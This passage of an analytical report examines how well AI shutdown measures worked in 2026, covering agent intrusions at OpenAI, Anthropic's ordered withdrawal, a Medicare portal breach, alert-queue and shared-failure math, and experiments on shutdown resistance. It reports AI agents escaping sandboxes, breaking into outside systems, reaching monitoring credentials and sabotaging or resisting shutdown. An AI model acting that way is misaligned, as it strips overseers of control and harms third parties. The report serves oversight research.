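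Wijk and colleagues can't confirm most of the times in this section. OpenAI limited their work to 26 June through 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. Their work did not cover OpenAI's detection, response or safeguards. They had to estimate when individual actions happened, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read material that would have taken people far too long to read. Their figures for the number of agents are therefore good approximations, but can't be used to check the 5 hours and 34 minutes of 19 July.

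For that interval, the public has only OpenAI's account. The company says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated its key findings, but it has not said whether they checked the response times. Its documents also differ on some details. For example, the technical report has the rebuilt package store online on 6 July, while the summary's timeline lists the rebuild under 8 July. The two-day discrepancy is probably just loose editing, but it matters because the repair lasted less than two days.

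OpenAI had deliberately reduced the agents' safeguards, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how its customer products would behave. The response is better evidence of how the company would handle another incident, because it would have to recognise an alert and decide whether to stop the model whichever model was involved. That evidence applies to the company as it was in July, before the 30-minute rules, the wider monitoring and Control Room.

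## Other shutdowns, pauses and late notices of 2026

The July intrusion showed how long OpenAI took to find and stop its own agents. Other episodes in 2026 can serve as unplanned tests of whether a company can limit a stop to the right users, how much work a pause covers, whether an automatic stop works, and how soon the owner of an affected system learns of the incident.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of two models

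On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, the company received a US government order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to ensure compliance. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

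Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the method had exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It complied with the order but called it a misunderstanding. Because the government had already judged the danger and decided to stop the model, the episode tests only the last two steps of the response chain, action and confirmation.

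According to an Axios headline cited by Perez, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models* describes the notice as "mere hours". Neither figure measures how long the withdrawal took. Anthropic announced on 12 June that it was removing access, but did not say when the last user lost it. Bloomberg's report that both models were off is timestamped almost exactly 24 hours after the order arrived. The withdrawal therefore took about a day at most, and no more than 90 minutes if Anthropic met the deadline in the headline.

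The stop cut off all customers' access to the models but did not shut down every copy. The order did not cover Anthropic's American employees, and the company did not say in its statement whether they kept using the models internally. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The main failure was that the shutdown also cut off American customers, whom the order did not target, because Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time. According to Financial Express, the National Security Agency reportedly lost Mythos too, and Indian companies lost the early access Anthropic had given them days earlier. Anthropic wrote that the recalled model was deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", but nobody can calculate how much of the disruption was unnecessary without knowing how many of them were American.

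The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers to consider whether they need internal controls for assessing users' nationality. These controls would help with another order based on nationality, but not with one that singled out an industry or a type of request. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the ability to suspend accounts, users and patterns of use rather than nationalities.

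In late June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to trusted cyber-defenders, while Fable 5 stayed restricted (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). Financial Express put the number of these defenders at more than 100 companies and institutions. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, probably because it had few users and Anthropic knew who they were. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Moon (2026), in *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, reported that users would start to regain access the next day.

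Before access was fully restored, Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the method that had worried the government. Perez observes that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit this kind of staged, evidence-based reopening. Stopping took at most a day and reopening took more than two weeks, so most of the disruption came from the lack of an agreed process for reopening.

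The government also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 that month, and the company complied under protest. The delay did not test any shutdown measure, because OpenAI had not yet released the model to the public.

### Pauses that companies chose

OpenAI announced three pauses in its research between July and September.

| Pause | What stopped | What carried on | Condition for resuming | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
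| After the July intrusion | Frontier models' output in research clusters, for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Runs without those abilities | A check that each workload could safely resume | Different dates for different workloads |
| August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Safer research environments and wider monitoring | After two weeks, except for the largest planned run |
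| September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Work on less capable models | A verified repair and further attempts to break the system | 1 October |

After the July intrusion, OpenAI fairly quickly restored a limited way for models to run code, then assessed the affected workloads one at a time. Some could resume under the new controls, while others needed further changes. OpenAI's stop was more precise than Anthropic's in June because OpenAI could tell its own research jobs apart.

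Two weeks into the August pause, OpenAI resumed most of the affected training but held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until it had more evidence of the model's alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra*. Some work on Astra met the new security standards and continued, but OpenAI held a significant number of other Astra workloads until it moved them to safer environments, giving priority to safety and alignment research.

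A planned pause like OpenAI's in August is a weak test of an emergency stop. The company chose the date and the jobs, and no agent was doing damage while staff worked through the list. The pause shows that OpenAI was willing to delay valuable work and able to halt a class of jobs, but it doesn't show how quickly the company could halt them.

In the September episode, an automatic stop failed when it was needed, as Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) also reports. Staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The acknowledgement came 18 minutes after the agent's first outside contact, so the run continued for about 2 hours and 48 minutes after that contact.

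According to Help Net Security, the 30-minute pause rule from August applied to all reinforcement learning with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later referred to pausing "all other" work on its most capable models, which suggests that the September model belonged to this group. This makes the delay harder to excuse, although the rule also depended on the alert's severity, and severity ratings turned out to be unreliable.

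OpenAI's review found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by a similar route, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. Monitoring had not assigned the expected severity to all of them. In some cases, the assessment treated an agent as contained because it had failed to get the information it was trying to get, even though it had sent requests to outside services.

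This makes it impossible to calculate a probability of failure on demand. The automatic stop failed on the one demand that OpenAI has described in detail. OpenAI may have had successful stops that it had no reason to publicise, which would lower the failure rate. If the automatic stop was also supposed to end the under-rated cases and didn't, the rate would be higher.

The start date of the wider September pause is slightly unclear. OpenAI stopped the affected run on 20 September and wrote that it had "subsequently decided" to pause the rest. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as resuming on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, so OpenAI counts from 20 September. Either it made the wider decision that same day, or it counts from when it stopped the affected run. The company also said that it was resuming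 "internal inference", so the pause probably never affected customers.

OpenAI had required staff to validate the repair and probe the system for further weaknesses before training resumed. To find those weaknesses, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before restarting training, but it abandoned the model from the September run. Without the pause, the same flaws would have been open to agents in training.

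OpenAI itself judged that it had met the conditions. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI did not disclose that training had resumed until 23 October, so for 22 days outsiders could have believed that the pause was still in force.

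Anthropic said in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had also halted cyber evaluations by outside testers and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. The halt followed break-ins during tests, so it removed a known source of harm. But while outside testers are idle, a developer learns less about how dangerous its models are.

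### The Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI gave a question about medical spending to an internal agent that lacked the usual public safeguards. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal belonging to another, Services Australia. It reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

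Government emails and text messages released in November show the timing of the response. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
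| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia first see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

The agent broke in when it was still 18 June in the United States. The email came 83 days later in either country's time. A count of 84 days comes from mixing the US date of the break-in with the Australian date of the email.

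OpenAI found the breach in a review of past runs, too late to stop the agent. The 54 days it took to document the incident make its ordinary monitoring look better than it was, because the company began the review only after the Hugging Face intrusion. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not emailed the agency. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 processors and costs more than $500,000 a day.

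OpenAI knew about the breach for the next 29 days but, Kwon explained, wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He apologised and said the company had learned to inform people even with partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) adds that OpenAI has promised immediate notice and regular updates in future. The delay was longer than any deadline for reporting AI incidents to authorities, though most of those deadlines would probably not have applied to this breach.

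By September, OpenAI had also set public disclosure targets of six business days for incidents that are "ready for disclosure" and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Twelve business days from 12 August would have ended on 28 August, almost two weeks before the email. OpenAI decides when an incident is ready, so the shorter target is less strict than it sounds.

The notice then took another five and a half days to have any effect. OpenAI sent it to an address meant for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for 35 and a half hours. Staff began to validate the claim on Monday, after the weekend. They confirmed the weakness on Tuesday, rated its impact as low and took the portal offline at 6 pm. A company that records only when it sends a notice would miss this part of the delay.

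The victim took the portal offline 88 days after the agent had used the weakness. Doing so could still protect against other intruders. For at least 34 of those days, OpenAI knew of a way into a government server that was still online. The known harm was minor, but the same delay could be far more damaging if a server held patient records.

### Break-ins during outside tests

OpenAI's models also attacked a real website during a test by Irregular, a security contractor. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison (2026), Irregular was running exercises in which a model tries to break into a fictional target. Irregular had meant to keep the exercises offline, but a configuration error left them connected to the internet, and the fictional target shared its name with a real domain. The model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. OpenAI's post, which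 Willison linked on 5 August, also covers an attack during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. It also reported that a malicious software package published by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. If the earliest break-in happened in April, the public heard of it at least 91 days later. The victims may have heard sooner, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 83 days in the Medicare case.

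In these tests, the belief that the environment was isolated may have slowed detection, because staff who think a model can reach only a mock target have little reason to treat a successful attack as an emergency. An Anthropic spokesperson told reporters that the field needs shared standards for building and securing evaluation environments (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Such standards would mainly prevent incidents. To find the ones that still occur, someone would also have to check which addresses the models contacted during a test.

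### Perez's study of 1,213 incidents

All these cases come from a few large developers, mostly OpenAI. Perez's study is much broader. He used a May 2026 snapshot of the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms, so his study includes none of the episodes above. He coded 1,400 incidents and excluded 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

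Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded every incident without seeing each other's answers. They recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Where a stop was possible but missing, they also recorded whether the gap was technical or one of legal or institutional authority. Perez resolved disagreements by rules he had set in advance and decided the hard cases himself.

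| Outcome | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 | 20% |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 | 28% |
| A stop was technically possible, but the authority to require or perform it was missing | 506 | 42% |
| A stop was conceivable, but the technology was missing | 126 | 10% |

No stop occurred in roughly 80% of the incidents, but that figure includes incidents where a usable stop was available. Only the 632 incidents in the last two rows, or 52% of the total, lacked a usable stop. The gap was legal in four out of five of those 632.

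The 340 unused stops matter most for effective capacity, because a measure was available and nobody used it. Perez's categories don't separate the possible reasons. OpenAI could have ended the Medicare agent's run if anyone had been aware of the breach, so a case like that would presumably count as an unused stop. A case in which managers understood the danger and refused to act would presumably count too, although the first calls for better detection and the second for different incentives or an outside authority.

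The 80% is also not a probability of failure on demand. The database collects things that went wrong, so a stop that quietly prevents harm is less likely to enter it. Perez also defines a stop strictly, so withdrawing a system after the harm is complete doesn't count. When a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall in 2016, the mall withdrew its robots within days, but the coding records no stop.

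The coding is fairly reliable on whether a stop occurred and less so on what could have happened instead. The two models agreed in 80% of cases on the first question and 60% on the second, with Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) at 0.46 and 0.32. Perez re-examined 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five. No agreement figure exists for the choice between legal and technical gaps.

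That choice depends heavily on Perez's convention of counting deepfakes and other AI-generated content on platforms as legal gaps. He did so because, in his view, the main things missing were a legal duty and a remedy that works across borders. He acknowledges that reliably screening such content before publication isn't technically feasible, so another researcher could reasonably classify many of these cases as technical. His overall pattern still holds when he uses only the incidents on which both models agreed.

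The pattern reverses for agentic systems. Among those for which a stop was possible but missing, the gap was technical in 30 cases and legal in five. Perez did not plan this comparison in advance, and the models agreed less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it. His definition of an agentic system also includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots, one involved another kind of system, and only six involved software agents like those at OpenAI.

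## Conditions under which measures fall short of their rating

Most of the slow or incomplete stops of 2026 had several causes at once, which makes it hard to tell what a company should repair. The table lists eight degraded conditions separately, with the step of the response chain that each mainly affects.

| Degraded condition | How it weakens a measure | Step mainly affected | Main evidence |
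|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | Alerts wait in a queue, and people stop taking them seriously | Recognition | Studies of hospital alarms |
| Absent or unsure staff | Nobody answers, or nobody knows who may decide | Recognition and decision | OpenAI's September training run |
| Incomplete inventory | The stop misses whatever is not on the list | Action and confirmation | The checkpoint OpenAI found on 29 July |
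| Shared dependency | One fault disables a measure and its backup | Any, often several | Facebook's outage of 2021 |
| Compromised control system | An intruder can blind or disable the measure | Detection, action and confirmation | The July intrusion |
| Pressure not to stop | Stopping has a visible cost, and the danger is uncertain | Decision | Mostly indirect |
| Copies out of reach | The developer doesn't control the machines | Action | Analyses of published and leaked weights |
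| A system that does not cooperate | It ignores a request or interferes with the mechanism | Action | Laboratory experiments |

### Overload

Suppose two responders each need 30 minutes to investigate an alert, so together they clear four an hour. If six arrive every hour, the queue grows by two an hour. After three hours, six alerts are waiting, and the wait for a new one is:

wait = alerts in the queue ÷ alerts cleared per hour = 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 hours

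The investigation takes another 30 minutes, so a decision comes two hours after the alert, even with both responders working at full speed. If one is ill, the queue reaches 12 alerts in the same three hours, and a new alert waits six hours.

Queues also form when the team can handle the average load, because alerts arrive in bursts. A standard queueing model assumes that alerts arrive at random and that handling times vary widely around the 30-minute average. With these two responders, the model gives an average wait of 10 minutes at two alerts an hour, 39 minutes at three and 128 minutes at 3.6. At 3.6 alerts an hour, the team is busy 90% of the time and would miss a 30-minute deadline for most alerts.

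False alarms alone can fill this capacity. If a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, the monitor produces 100 false alerts a day. The two responders could clear only 96, even working around the clock. Handling the most severe alerts first helps if the severity ratings are right, but OpenAI's review in September found that some were wrong.

People also respond differently after many false alarms, an effect that hospital researchers call alarm fatigue. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew and colleagues, 2014) reports more than 2.5 million alarms from 461 patients in five intensive care units over 31 days. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms for irregular heartbeats and found that 89% were false. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that they responded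 more slowly when the previous two hours had included more alarms that needed no action.

Security staff spend longer investigating alerts than nurses do, so fatigue may affect them to a different degree. It might even shorten the queue, because responders who expect a false alarm may close alerts after a quick look. A company that measures only how fast its staff close alerts would then record an improvement while they were missing more real incidents.

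### Absent or unsure staff

Many organisations that use agents have no night shift. If staff work from nine to five on weekdays, they cover 40 of the week's 168 hours. An alert that arrives at a random time waits about 15 hours on average for staff to be on shift, and one that arrives just after five on Friday waits 64 hours. An on-call roster reduces this delay only if the person on call answers.

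A stop that takes effect automatically when nobody answers would not depend on reaching one person by phone. But false alarms at night would then end legitimate work, which would give staff a reason to disable the automatic stop.

Staff who are present may not know whether they are allowed to act, as in the two and a half hours of confusion in September. The problem can be worse when two organisations share responsibility. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure from Australia's national science agency, lists unclear responsibility between vendor and operator as one cause of slow responses. For example, a power company may expect the vendor to stop a faulty assistant while the vendor waits for instructions from the company.

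### Incomplete inventories

A stop can reach only what the operator knows about or what passes through a point that the operator controls. If a company's list contains 90% of its agents and the stop ends 98% of those on the list, its real completeness is:

0.90 × 0.98 = 88%

The company would report 98%. Better stopping equipment could raise the real figure to at most 90%, so the company would gain more by finding the missing agents.

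Thapa and colleagues use the term "shadow AI" for AI systems that staff use without approval or documentation, such as a public chatbot that an engineer might use to troubleshoot equipment or analyse an incident. Such use also escapes logging and security review, so an unlisted agent is harder to detect. Developers can lose track of their own models too, even when staff are looking for them, as happened with OpenAI's overlooked checkpoint.

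Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) point out in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that governments must know where AI chips are before they can inspect them or shut them down. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development. By its preliminary estimate, no technological obstacle prevents officials from tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centres, but chips that securely report their own location did not yet have working prototypes. Officials would therefore depend on sales records and visits, which miss chips moved afterwards.

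### Shared dependencies

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. Santosh Janardhan, then the company's head of infrastructure, explained a day later that engineers doing routine maintenance had issued a command to check the capacity of the network linking Facebook's data centres. A fault in the tool that should have blocked the command let it through, and it disconnected all the data centres. Facebook's name servers, which tell other computers where to find its services, could no longer reach the data centres and withdrew their own addresses from the internet.

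Facebook's engineers then found that many of the tools they needed for the repair depended on the same network and name servers. The outage had disabled both their normal access and the separate emergency network meant as a backup, so the company had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down.

An AI developer could be in the same position if its stop command, staff chat and login system all run on the network that an incident disrupts. Agents that depend on that network might stop too, but those running elsewhere could continue. OpenAI's Control Room handles one such failure by rejecting every request when the service goes down, which also stops legitimate research.

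Engineers calculate the effect of a shared cause of failure with the beta-factor model, first developed for nuclear reactors. Suppose a developer has two shutdown measures and each fails once in 100 demands (*p* = 0.01). If the failures are independent, both measures fail together once in 10,000 demands (*p*²).

The model instead assumes that a fraction β of each stop's failures has a cause that disables both. Each stop then has a shared failure probability of β*p* and a separate one of (1 − β)*p*. Both stops fail if the shared cause occurs or if each happens to fail separately:

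P(both fail) ≈ β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]²

With β = 10%:

P(both fail) ≈ 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081

This is about 1 in 925, nearly 11 times the rate expected if failures were independent, and the shared cause accounts for over 90% of it.

| Arrangement | All stops fail together |
|---|---|
| Two stops, independent | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two stops, β = 10% | About 1 in 925 |
| Three stops, β = 10%, same shared cause | About 1 in 1,000 |
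| Two stops, β = 5% | About 1 in 1,700 |
| Two stops, β = 1% | About 1 in 5,000 |

A third stop adds almost nothing if whatever disables the first two also disables it. Halving the share of failures that the stops have in common, for example by giving the backup its own login system and network, helps much more. The 10% figure for that share is an assumption, though a common one for industrial sensors and valves. Two software stops that need the same login server could share far more of their failures.

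Thapa and colleagues warn that otherwise independent infrastructure operators may rely on the same models, cloud providers, software libraries or update channels. If two hospitals plan to cover for each other in an emergency but use agents from the same vendor, one faulty update could leave both unable to help.

### A compromised control system

In the beta-factor model, failures happen by chance, but an intruder can choose what to attack and will look for whatever several safeguards have in common. An intruder who controls the login system could issue new credentials as fast as staff revoke the old ones, and one who controls the monitoring could hide the activity or make a stop appear complete. The reliability a company measured during ordinary faults is therefore weak evidence of how the same stop would work during an attack.

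The July agents got as far as obtaining credentials for OpenAI's monitoring sensors. This shows that agents can reach part of a control system, but not that they can prevent a shutdown.

An attacker may also mislead the people who operate the stop. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical electricity company whose AI assistant helps staff sort incidents. An attacker tampers with a source the assistant consults, causing it to recommend an unsafe switching action. The operator is short of time, tired from constant alerts and lacks information, and accepts the recommendation because it looks like normal procedure. Several degraded conditions combine in this example, even though the emergency controls work perfectly.

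Controls outside the compromised software are harder to defeat. Barnett and colleagues note that software for monitoring or restricting AI work may be easier to subvert than other methods. In 2025 they judged that both this software and restrictions built into chips were far from ready for a coordinated halt. They saw no technological obstacle to data-centre controls, such as switches that turn off the chips. But these would usually stop much unrelated work, so staff are likely to hesitate before using them.

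### Pressure not to stop

Suppose ending a training run costs £200,000 in lost work and one severe alert in 50 is real. Letting the run continue after the real alert would cause £50 million in damage. Ending the run on all 50 alerts costs £10 million and prevents that damage, so the company should do it. But 49 of the 50 stops will look like mistakes afterwards, and the person who ordered them may have to justify each one. An employee who expects blame for a false alarm, but not for waiting, has good reason to ask for more evidence before stopping a run.

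There is little direct evidence that pressure keeps staff from shutting systems down, because companies rarely publish why staff did not stop something. On-call staff at OpenAI advised against stopping a run on 27 June, for instance, but they may not have seen the danger. Pressure is easier to document in critical infrastructure, where Thapa and colleagues list continuous operation and short windows for testing among the normal constraints. A water company can't easily switch off a system that controls its pumps, and may have few chances to practise doing so.

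OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule eases the pressure on individual responders by making the stop the expected choice.

### Copies outside the developer's reach

A developer's shutdown never reaches copies of a model on other people's machines, whereas a queue or a missed page causes a shortfall only occasionally. A claim that a company can withdraw a model "worldwide" is therefore accurate only for the copies that it and its partners host.

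Barnett and colleagues list two technical ways to limit the damage from leaked weights: models that run only on particular hardware, and models that nobody can retrain to unlock dangerous abilities. In 2025 they rated both as lacking functional prototypes. If a dangerous model could run on home computers, authorities might also have to monitor those computers, and they considered such monitoring equally far from ready.

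The more practical measures are those taken before a model's weights leak. Barnett and colleagues saw no technological hurdle to giving users controlled access instead of the weights, or to limiting the open release of models with dangerous abilities, but they thought that protecting weights from theft still needed significant effort. These measures don't make a shutdown more effective once copies have spread, but they keep more copies where a shutdown can reach them.

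### Systems that do not cooperate

An agent can weaken a shutdown measure by ignoring a request to stop or by interfering with the mechanism. Researchers have tested this mostly in artificial environments, and the results depend strongly on the instructions the agent receives.

*Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, published in September 2026 by Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff, tested whether agents would interfere with the shutdown of another agent. Across 17 models, agents interfered in 38.3% of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs, according to Financial Express.

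According to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), the researchers asked the agents only to explore their environment and gave them no task that a shutdown would interrupt. This rules out one explanation, that the agents interfered with the shutdown to finish their work. The researchers then varied the conditions.

| Change in the experiment | Effect on interference |
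|---|---|
| More agents | Increased |
| A shutdown that seemed more final | Increased |
| An explicit ban on interfering | Decreased, but did not disappear |
| An unfamiliar agent to shut down | Decreased |
| Shutdown presented as routine | Decreased considerably |
| A task unrelated to the shutdown | Almost disappeared |
| A task that itself triggered the shutdown | Increased again |

The effect of an unrelated task suggests that the 38.3% figure is a poor estimate for agents with ordinary work to do. Agents with nothing to do but explore may be more likely to tamper with whatever they find. But the last row matters for companies that let one agent manage others, because a managing agent may have to carry out a shutdown as part of its job. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz had already found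 deception and sabotage that protected other models from shutdown. A company can avoid relying on a managing agent by having ordinary software or a person carry out the shutdown.

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether models would avoid their own shutdown. It gave each model a series of maths problems and warned it partway through that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad (2026) reviews the results for 13 models in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

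Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told that the shutdown mattered more than its current task. Its rate fell to 2% only when it was told that the shutdown took priority over everything else.

*Shutdown resistance revisited*, BlueDot Impact's replication, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with Palisade's 23.4% in 1,000 runs. The replication's margin of error, 8% to 22%, only just overlaps with Palisade's margin. The behaviour therefore also occurred outside Palisade's runs, but its exact frequency is uncertain.

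Critics objected mainly that the instructions were ambiguous. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* recreated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. The model complied in 7% of runs without advance instructions and in 84% when told beforehand to accept a shutdown. When told clearly that shutdown took priority, it complied in all 1,000 runs, even when the researchers added that a newer model would replace it. The same instructions eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini. All three models also complied when the shutdown came after they had finished the maths.

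The DeepMind team concluded that the models were trying to complete the task and that the test provides little evidence that they wanted to survive. Gemini often wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown might be part of a puzzle. The team accepted that resistance could return in another environment and that harm from misunderstood instructions remains a real risk.

Palisade's follow-up tests used clearer instructions but didn't eliminate resistance to shutdown. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reports that resistance was more common when Palisade told models they would never run again. DeepMind then tried Palisade's clarified wording in DeepMind's environment and found it less effective than its own wording, which supports the view that small differences in wording matter a lot.

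One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that obedience to a clear order doesn't remove the concern. A model may still work out that avoiding shutdown helps it achieve many goals, and developers can't explicitly prohibit every harmful shortcut. A supporter of DeepMind's conclusion replied that the results can be explained without a general tendency to avoid shutdown, because the models had a specific task that the shutdown would interrupt. The September 2026 experiment is harder to explain this way, since its agents had no task to protect.

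Thorstad adds that Palisade used a single task with no serious harm at stake and that most of the resistance under clear instructions came from one model. These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the results, but they are less reassuring about a stop that depends on an agent's cooperation. Operators write an agent's instructions before they know what will go wrong, so the instructions may be ambiguous. If a small ambiguity can make the agent ignore a stop, the measure is unreliable whether or not the agent tends to preserve itself.

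In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic placed 16 models in simulated companies with access to email. According to Lawfare, the most powerful models attempted crimes in a very high share of cases when misconduct seemed necessary to achieve their goal or avoid shutdown. This experiment measured a different behaviour from Palisade's, so its rates can't be combined with the others.

None of these percentages is a failure rate for shutdowns enforced outside the model. An agent can prevent such a shutdown only if it both tries to interfere and succeeds:

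P(failure through interference) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

In the shutdown experiments, the researchers deliberately put the shutdown mechanism within the agents' reach. An agent cannot prevent a shutdown by ignoring a message when an inference engine refuses the job's requests or a technician switches off the machine. It would have to gain control of the engine, the machine or the people operating them.

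Suppose agents attempt to interfere 38.3% of the time, but only one attempt in 1,000 reaches the outside mechanism. The stop then fails for this reason about once in every 2,600 times it is used. The true attempt rate could be higher than in the laboratory, because an emergency is more likely to involve an agent that is already misbehaving, or lower, because an agent with an unrelated task may seldom interfere. Financial Express also cites a report that some systems behave differently when they know they are being monitored.

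A low success rate per agent may not be enough protection when there are many agents. With 1,200 agents, as on the July message board, the same assumptions give a 37% chance that at least one reaches the mechanism if their attempts are independent. In practice, the attempts would not be independent. A barrier that holds against one agent will probably hold against others with the same abilities, but an agent that finds a way through may tell the rest.

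## Tests that reveal the gap, and what their results prove

A company can test a shutdown measure in many ways, from reading the plan to breaking part of its own system during a night drill. The table lists eight methods, and the first seven run roughly from the cheapest to the one most like a real incident. The replay test comes last because it uses the records of a past incident.

| Method | What the testers do | What they learn | What the result can't show |
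|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Read the plan, the duty roster and the rules on authority | Whether the plan covers every step | Whether anyone follows it |
| Hazard analysis | Work out how each control could lead to harm | Ways in which the measure could fail | How often it fails |
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through a scenario | What responders know and who they think decides | How long a stop takes |
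| Component test | Operate one part, such as the stop command | That part's speed and reliability | Whether staff would use it in time |
| Announced live drill | Stop a real system at a time the staff know | Action, confirmation and completeness | Detection, or the response of a surprised night shift |
| Unannounced drill | Stop a real system at a hidden time | The time for the whole response chain | Performance under conditions absent that day |
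| Fault injection | Disable part of the response on purpose | Performance with that fault | The effect of faults nobody thought of |
| Replay test | Run a new safeguard on old records | Whether it would have flagged that incident | Whether it would flag a different one |

### Reviews on paper

A document review can find some gaps before anyone tests the systems. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI had no working system to end an evaluation when nobody answered the alert, and a reviewer could have learned this from the company's plan alone.

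Since October, reviewers have also had a more specific checklist of ten voluntary practices, published by three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) for companies that train and test highly capable agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence". According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, companies should have shutdown policies for unintended activity, failed controls, and monitors that break down or that someone tampers with. Monitor failures are easy to overlook because most response plans begin with an alert, and a broken monitor doesn't raise one.

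In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society ranked incident-response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness. Specifications for high-end red-teaming came second, though several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming. The ranking reflects expert opinion and doesn't show how much a playbook improves a response.

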